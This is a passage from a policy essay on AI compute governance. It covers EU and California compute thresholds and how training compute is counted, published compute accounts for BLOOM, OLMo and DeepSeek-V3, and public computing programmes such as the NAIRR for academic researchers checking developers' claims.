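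The Commission's guidelines require developers to aim for a compute estimate accurate to within 30 per cent, so a company could honestly report 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that had used 1.1 × 10²⁵. The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the AI Act, which only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret with authority. Formal technical standards could settle more of the detail, but the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models in October 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

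The EU also requires developers to record the computing resources and energy used for a model and to show the record to the AI Office on request. The Commission must protect trade secrets in what it receives, and the public has no right to see the record.

Recommendation 9 and the guidelines treat research and failed attempts differently. In 2020, "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" called for an account of everything relevant to a project. The Commission wants to know how much computing shaped one model, and an abandoned experiment contributes to the model only through what the human designers learned from it.

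### Published accounts

The closest to the full account was for BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM* (2022), Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat reported that the final training run took 1.08 million chip-hours and 433 megawatt-hours of electricity. Adding the smaller models, experiments and evaluations that the project had run on the same machine brought the total to 1,163 megawatt-hours, of which the final run used 37 per cent.

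Ai2, a non-profit institute, did something similar for its OLMo models and a few related ones. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), Morrison and colleagues included failed runs and experiments used to choose settings. This development work had about half the environmental impact of the final training runs. Jesse Dodge, a co-author, had earlier urged researchers to publish how much computation they used, in work that Brundage and colleagues cite.

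For every unit of energy used in final training, BLOOM's other work used about 1.7 units and Ai2's used about half a unit. There is therefore no standard factor for estimating a project's total energy use from the published figure for its final run.

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which it priced at $5.6 million. The total covers only initial training, an extension that lets the model handle longer texts, and final adjustments. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data, but many news reports treated the $5.6 million as the cost of creating the model.

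BLOOM and OLMo show that a detailed account is feasible, at least for an open project with little to keep secret. Both teams were mainly interested in climate impact, so they emphasised energy and carbon figures, which an auditor would have to convert into operations. Neither team designed its account for a sceptical outsider to verify, and no leading commercial developer has published a comparable account of a flagship model.

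### Compute as a proxy for risk

Even a perfect count of compute would be of limited use if compute were a poor predictor of danger. Sara Hooker, one of the 2020 report's 59 authors, made this objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Ansari quotes Hooker as calling the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

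Part of Hooker's evidence is that small models keep outperforming larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024) outperformed Falcon 180B (2023), which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Llama was trained on more text, about 15 trillion tokens compared with 3.5 trillion, so the gap in compute was smaller than the gap in parameters. By the standard formula, Llama used 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon used 3.8 × 10²⁴, about five times as much. DeepSeek-V3 is a harder case for regulators because it rivalled the leading American models of its time on many tests with about a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption.

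Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk", further removed from it than a model's capabilities are, and rejects using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) grants that capabilities and direct estimates of risk are better guides, but they are much harder to measure. Compute is easy to quantify and hard to disguise, and a developer knows how much it plans to use before training starts. A regulator can use it to choose which models to examine, then rely on tests of those models to decide what their developers must do.

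*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests can miss dangers nobody has thought to test for, whereas a compute limit does not depend on foreseeing them. This argument is fair, but it is strongest for models larger than any before, where surprises are most likely, and weak for a small model with a known dangerous skill.

The remaining disagreement is over how many models a compute threshold wrongly includes or misses. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. With a fixed threshold, a regulator would have to examine many models that were no longer near the frontier. If the threshold instead covered models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date, the forecast is about 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the workload steady, but capabilities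 do not become harmless because newer models have surpassed them.

Models below the compute threshold are the harder problem. In the findings of SB 53 (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The EU's power to designate such models helps only if somebody notices them. Ansari lists distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger one's outputs, among the ways to stay under a threshold. The Commission's counting rules leave that route partly open because they exclude the compute used to train the stronger model. The Commission also generally treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, and fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per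 cent.

### Reinforcement learning and inference-time compute

Changes in how developers build models have made compute harder to count. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem and training favours those that score well. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about six. Suppose a developer generates ten attempts of equal length and trains only on the best one. For each token used in training, generating the ten attempts takes about 20 operations per parameter and learning takes about six, for a total of 26. An estimate of 6 × *P* × *D* that counts only the selected tokens in *D* would leave out more than three-quarters of the compute. The EU's rule on discarded synthetic data appears to cover this case, and SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning, so developers who keep good records can count this compute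 under both laws.

Neither law's threshold counts inference-time compute, the computing a model uses while answering. A model may perform better if it reasons at length before replying, or if it produces several answers and software picks the best. Ansari notes, following Hooker, that such methods can alter a model's risk without further training. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP stays under the EU's 10²⁵ threshold no matter how long it works on a problem.

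This weakens the defence of training compute as a first filter, because that defence depends on a reasonably steady relation between training and capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* accepts that other measures become more important if the relation breaks down. The relation still partly holds, since more training tends to give a better starting point for long reasoning. But two models on the same side of the threshold can now differ greatly in capability, depending on how much hardware their users can afford.

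### A counter built into the chips

All the figures so far depend on what developers record and choose to report. Petrie and colleagues' design for a second, tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip could reduce that dependence. In 2025 they described how the design, called flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), could count operations across many accelerators.

Counting operations as they happen removes the need to assume a level of utilisation. But one chip does only a tiny part of a large training run, so the processors would have to exchange signed totals over the network and tie them to a particular model. The scheme would have to prevent the owner from leaving out a group of chips or splitting one run into several that each looked small.

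In the example of the 10,000 chips, a working counter would close most of the gap that could conceal a 10²⁵ FLOP run. It would not cover older chips that lack the extra processor. It also could not apply the Commission's exemptions on its own, because a multiplication in an abandoned experiment is identical to one in a run that ends in a product. The developer would still have to declare which computation belonged to which kind of run.

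## Public compute for academic researchers, 2020 to 2026

Good records can show how much computing went into a model, but finding out how the model behaves, or whether its training needed that much, requires running it or training it again. In Recommendation 10, Brundage and colleagues asked government funding bodies to "substantially increase" their spending on computing power for academics. They argued that academics are well placed to check a company's claims about its products because they usually have no financial stake in them, but that many lacked the machines to do so. This reason is narrower than others governments have for buying computers for universities, such as scientific discovery and national prestige.

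The 2020 report lists four uses for the extra computing power. The first is building open-source alternatives to commercial systems. Companies published most of their AI research at the time, so the cost of computing was often what stopped a university from making its own version of a company's model. The second is scrutinizing commercial models. Testing a model over the internet doesn't require a large computer, but a researcher with a local copy can test it more easily and may find problems that remote testing misses.

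Academics could also use AI to test AI, with programs that adapt as they search for failures or hidden biases. These searches may need a lot of computing. Lastly, academics could repeat a training run to check a developer's claim about how much computing it took. This check depends on a common way of counting computing, which recommendation 9 was meant to encourage.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft already gave some academics free computing. Brundage and colleagues thought this useful but unreliable in the long term, since such programmes depend on how well the company is doing. Relying on a company's generosity also makes a researcher less impartial, a point they did not raise. They left open whether governments should give researchers credits for commercial clouds, where they could negotiate bulk discounts, or build their own machines.

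"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" conceded that checking a model may take much less computing than training it, and that public money for academic computing might do more good elsewhere. It did not estimate how much computing the checks would need, so funders had no figure to weigh against other spending.

### The gap between industry and academia

Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the 2020 report, later led a study of how far universities had fallen behind industry. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and picked out the quarter that used the most computing for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65 per cent of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams built 81 per cent of them in 2022. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters that appeared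 that year, industry alone built 16 and academia alone built one.

In 2021, teams with industry authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reported hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams did. The gap was much wider between the largest models. The largest self-supervised model (one that learns from unlabelled data) from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a model of proteins. Although it was trained on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, it used less than 1 per cent of the computing behind industry's largest model.

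More chips would close only part of this gap. Besiroglu and colleagues also point to a shortage of engineers who can run large clusters, work that PhD students working alone or in small teams rarely learn to do. Some academics prefer questions that need little computing, so academia's small share of large models partly reflects choice.

### The American programme

The idea of a national computing resource for AI researchers predates recommendation 10. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" cites earlier advocates, including John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Li later sat on the task force that Congress ordered in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to plan a National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR.

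The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. Computers, data and other resources would take $2.25 billion, and most of the rest would fund an organisation to run the system. The initial capacity would be 48 to 60 million hours on machines with four GPUs each, enough to give 50,000 researchers 1,000 hours apiece. It could instead give 25,000 researchers 1,000 hours each and let up to 40 teams a year work on models the size of GPT-3. Capacity would triple by about the end of the second year.

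In January 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) and ten other federal agencies launched a much smaller program, the National AI Research Resource pilot, which President Biden's 2023 executive order had required. According to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), 27 of the first projects used NSF-funded machines and eight used the department's own. Some of the 35 studied the safety and security of language models, while others mapped permafrost or identified agricultural pests.

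Bates's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes one project close in spirit to recommendation 10. Doctoral students at the University of Utah tested the accuracy and trustworthiness of compressed language models, which are cheaper to run than the originals. Another award gave the Nobel laureate David Baker 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer to model biological interactions, including those of antibodies, which is valuable science but does not check anyone's claims about AI.

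The pilot continued after Trump revoked the order that created it. Government Executive (2026) reported that it was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making the resource permanent. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*, reports that it had served about 900 research teams and educators by September. NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre.

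That money pays for coordination and does not cover research or new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. It is therefore fairer to compare it with the $310 million that the Task Force budgeted over the first five years for the organisation it wanted to run the system. The new centre has about a ninth of that. Other budgets pay for the computers, including Horizon, a supercomputer in Texas that NSF expected to open in 2026 with 100 times the AI capability of Frontera, NSF's largest system when Bates wrote.

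The CREATE AI bill would give the NAIRR a basis in law. Senators reintroduced their version in April 2026, and in June the House Science Committee approved the House version 29 to 0.

### Britain and California

Britain committed £300 million in 2023 to an AI Research Resource built around two machines, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, while a large industrial cluster already had about 20,000 H100s in early 2024. The government has accepted a recommendation to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030.

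California's plans are less advanced. SB 53, its frontier AI law, also provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, and to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### What the programmes are for

The American programme has never listed checking companies' claims as a goal. It came closest in the pilot's first call for proposals, which gave "testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems" as its first research goal (Dillon 2024, *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals*). That goal would cover a project to test a company's claims, but also a hospital's test of its own diagnostic software. By September 2026 the NAIRR's goals were faster discovery, a trained workforce, wider use of public and private resources, and progress on "AI interpretability,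 security and trust". NSF introduced the operations centre mainly as a contribution to scientific discovery and American leadership.

Britain came closer to recommendation 10 in one respect, by promising its AI Safety Institute priority access to the new machines for research on advanced models. But the institute is a government body, and the recommendation was about universities. CalCompute is intended to support research that benefits the public and to widen access to computing.

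The American pilot also relied on companies that academics might want to check. NSF's launch announcement, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the partners. It included statements from two people who had co-written the 2020 report, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Andrew Trask of the non-profit OpenMined, on behalf of their organisations. Corporate partners let the pilot offer more than public machines alone could, but they also bring back the dependence on industry that Brundage and colleagues hoped to avoid.

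### What replication costs

Replication takes the most compute of the four uses. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 per cent utilisation, performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. Training GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10²³ operations, so repeating it would take about 219,000 chip-hours.

The table gives the cost of this run and two larger ones at $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek used in December 2024 to estimate the cost of its V3 model. Rental prices change, and at $3 every cost would be 50% higher. The last column shows how long each run would take on all of Isambard-AI, whose chips have roughly the peak speed assumed here.

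| Training run | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (3.15 × 10²³ FLOP) | 219,000 | $440,000 | 40 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | 53 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $139 million | 531 days |

A well-funded university group could now afford to repeat GPT-3's final training run, which was far beyond most academics' budgets in 2020. A single training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost more than a third of the $375 million that the Task Force wanted to spend on resources each year. These are minimum costs, since they exclude data, staff and failed attempts.

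After giving 25,000 researchers 1,000 hours each, the Task Force would have had between 2.3 and 3.5 million GPU-hours left for each of the 40 teams working on GPT-3-sized projects, at least ten times the figure in the table. Slower chips and repeated attempts probably account for most of the difference.

### Models that nobody outside can repeat

All of this depends on the researcher knowing what to run. Recommendation 10 was written when developers mostly published their methods, but that soon changed. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design, training data and training compute. Even with unlimited chips, a university could not have repeated the training run. It could have trained a different model, but testing it would have taught researchers little about OpenAI's.

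Besiroglu and colleagues describe the commercial pressures behind such secrecy. Companies want to protect their intellectual property, and they worry about misuse and the resulting damage to their reputations. But publishing also helps them recruit and impress investors. Among 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, all-academic teams released their code 81 per cent of the time. In the study's statistical model, the rate for all-industry teams was about 32 percentage points lower, although the sample is small.

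Secrecy most harms the fourth use, checking claims about compute. Even DeepSeek, which published V3's weights and much of its method, did not release the training data. Outsiders can still check whether the reported chip-hours are plausible for a model of that size, but this takes a page of arithmetic, not a supercomputer. Public compute has been more useful for building open-source alternatives such as BLOOM, which researchers could study without any company's permission.

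Researchers can do a great deal with models whose weights are public, and much of it is cheap. Suppose someone tests DeepSeek-V3 on 10,000 questions and the model processes 1,000 tokens for each. With two operations per token for each of the 37 billion parameters in use, the test takes

2 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 7.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

or about half an hour on the chip in the earlier example. Models usually use chips less efficiently when answering questions than in training, but at a tenth of the efficiency the test still takes only about five chip-hours. Training V3 took 2.8 million. An automated search with ten million questions would need about 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 at the same price.

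The concession about checking was therefore more important than its place in a footnote suggests. For many tests the obstacle is memory. All 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters have to be available, and even at 8 bits each they take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than eight 80-gigabyte H100s can hold. The researcher needs a large machine for only a short time, and a shared public resource can meet that need well.

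Academics have studied models released by companies for years. After Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, when it reached 65. The drawback is that companies decide which models academics can study closely. A company's closed model may also have different flaws from the open ones academics study.

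### Funding compute or granting access

To study a closed model, academics mainly need access to it. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend "structured access", in which a developer lets approved outsiders work with a model under controls on how they use or copy it. GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B both had programmes of this kind for researchers. This access costs the public little and also helps people who would never use a cluster, such as social scientists and ethicists.

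Company-run access programmes leave the company in charge of who gets in and what they can see. Besiroglu and colleagues found no standard rules for such programmes and suggest that the NAIRR could help to write them. To show why independence matters, they cite a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and others on the risks of large language models, over which one co-author reportedly lost her job at Google. A tenured professor has more job security than a company employee, but a company can still refuse to renew a professor's access.

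The CREATE AI Act would include structured access to AI models among the NAIRR's resources, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. The pilot already supplies some commercial models. Researchers at the University of Michigan used OpenAI's services through it to look for better energy-storage materials. But an auditor would want much more than permission to use a model, because an outsider can't check from its answers alone how a company trained it or whether it behaves differently after further training.

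Funding for computing therefore helps most when the model's weights are already public. To test claims about closed commercial systems, researchers first need access to those systems, however many chips they have. Funding and access could be combined if companies loaded their models into secure enclaves on university supercomputers. Unlike in the Gemini pilot, which ran on Google's own cloud, the company would not control the machine used to test its model. The university would then need enough chips to run the model.
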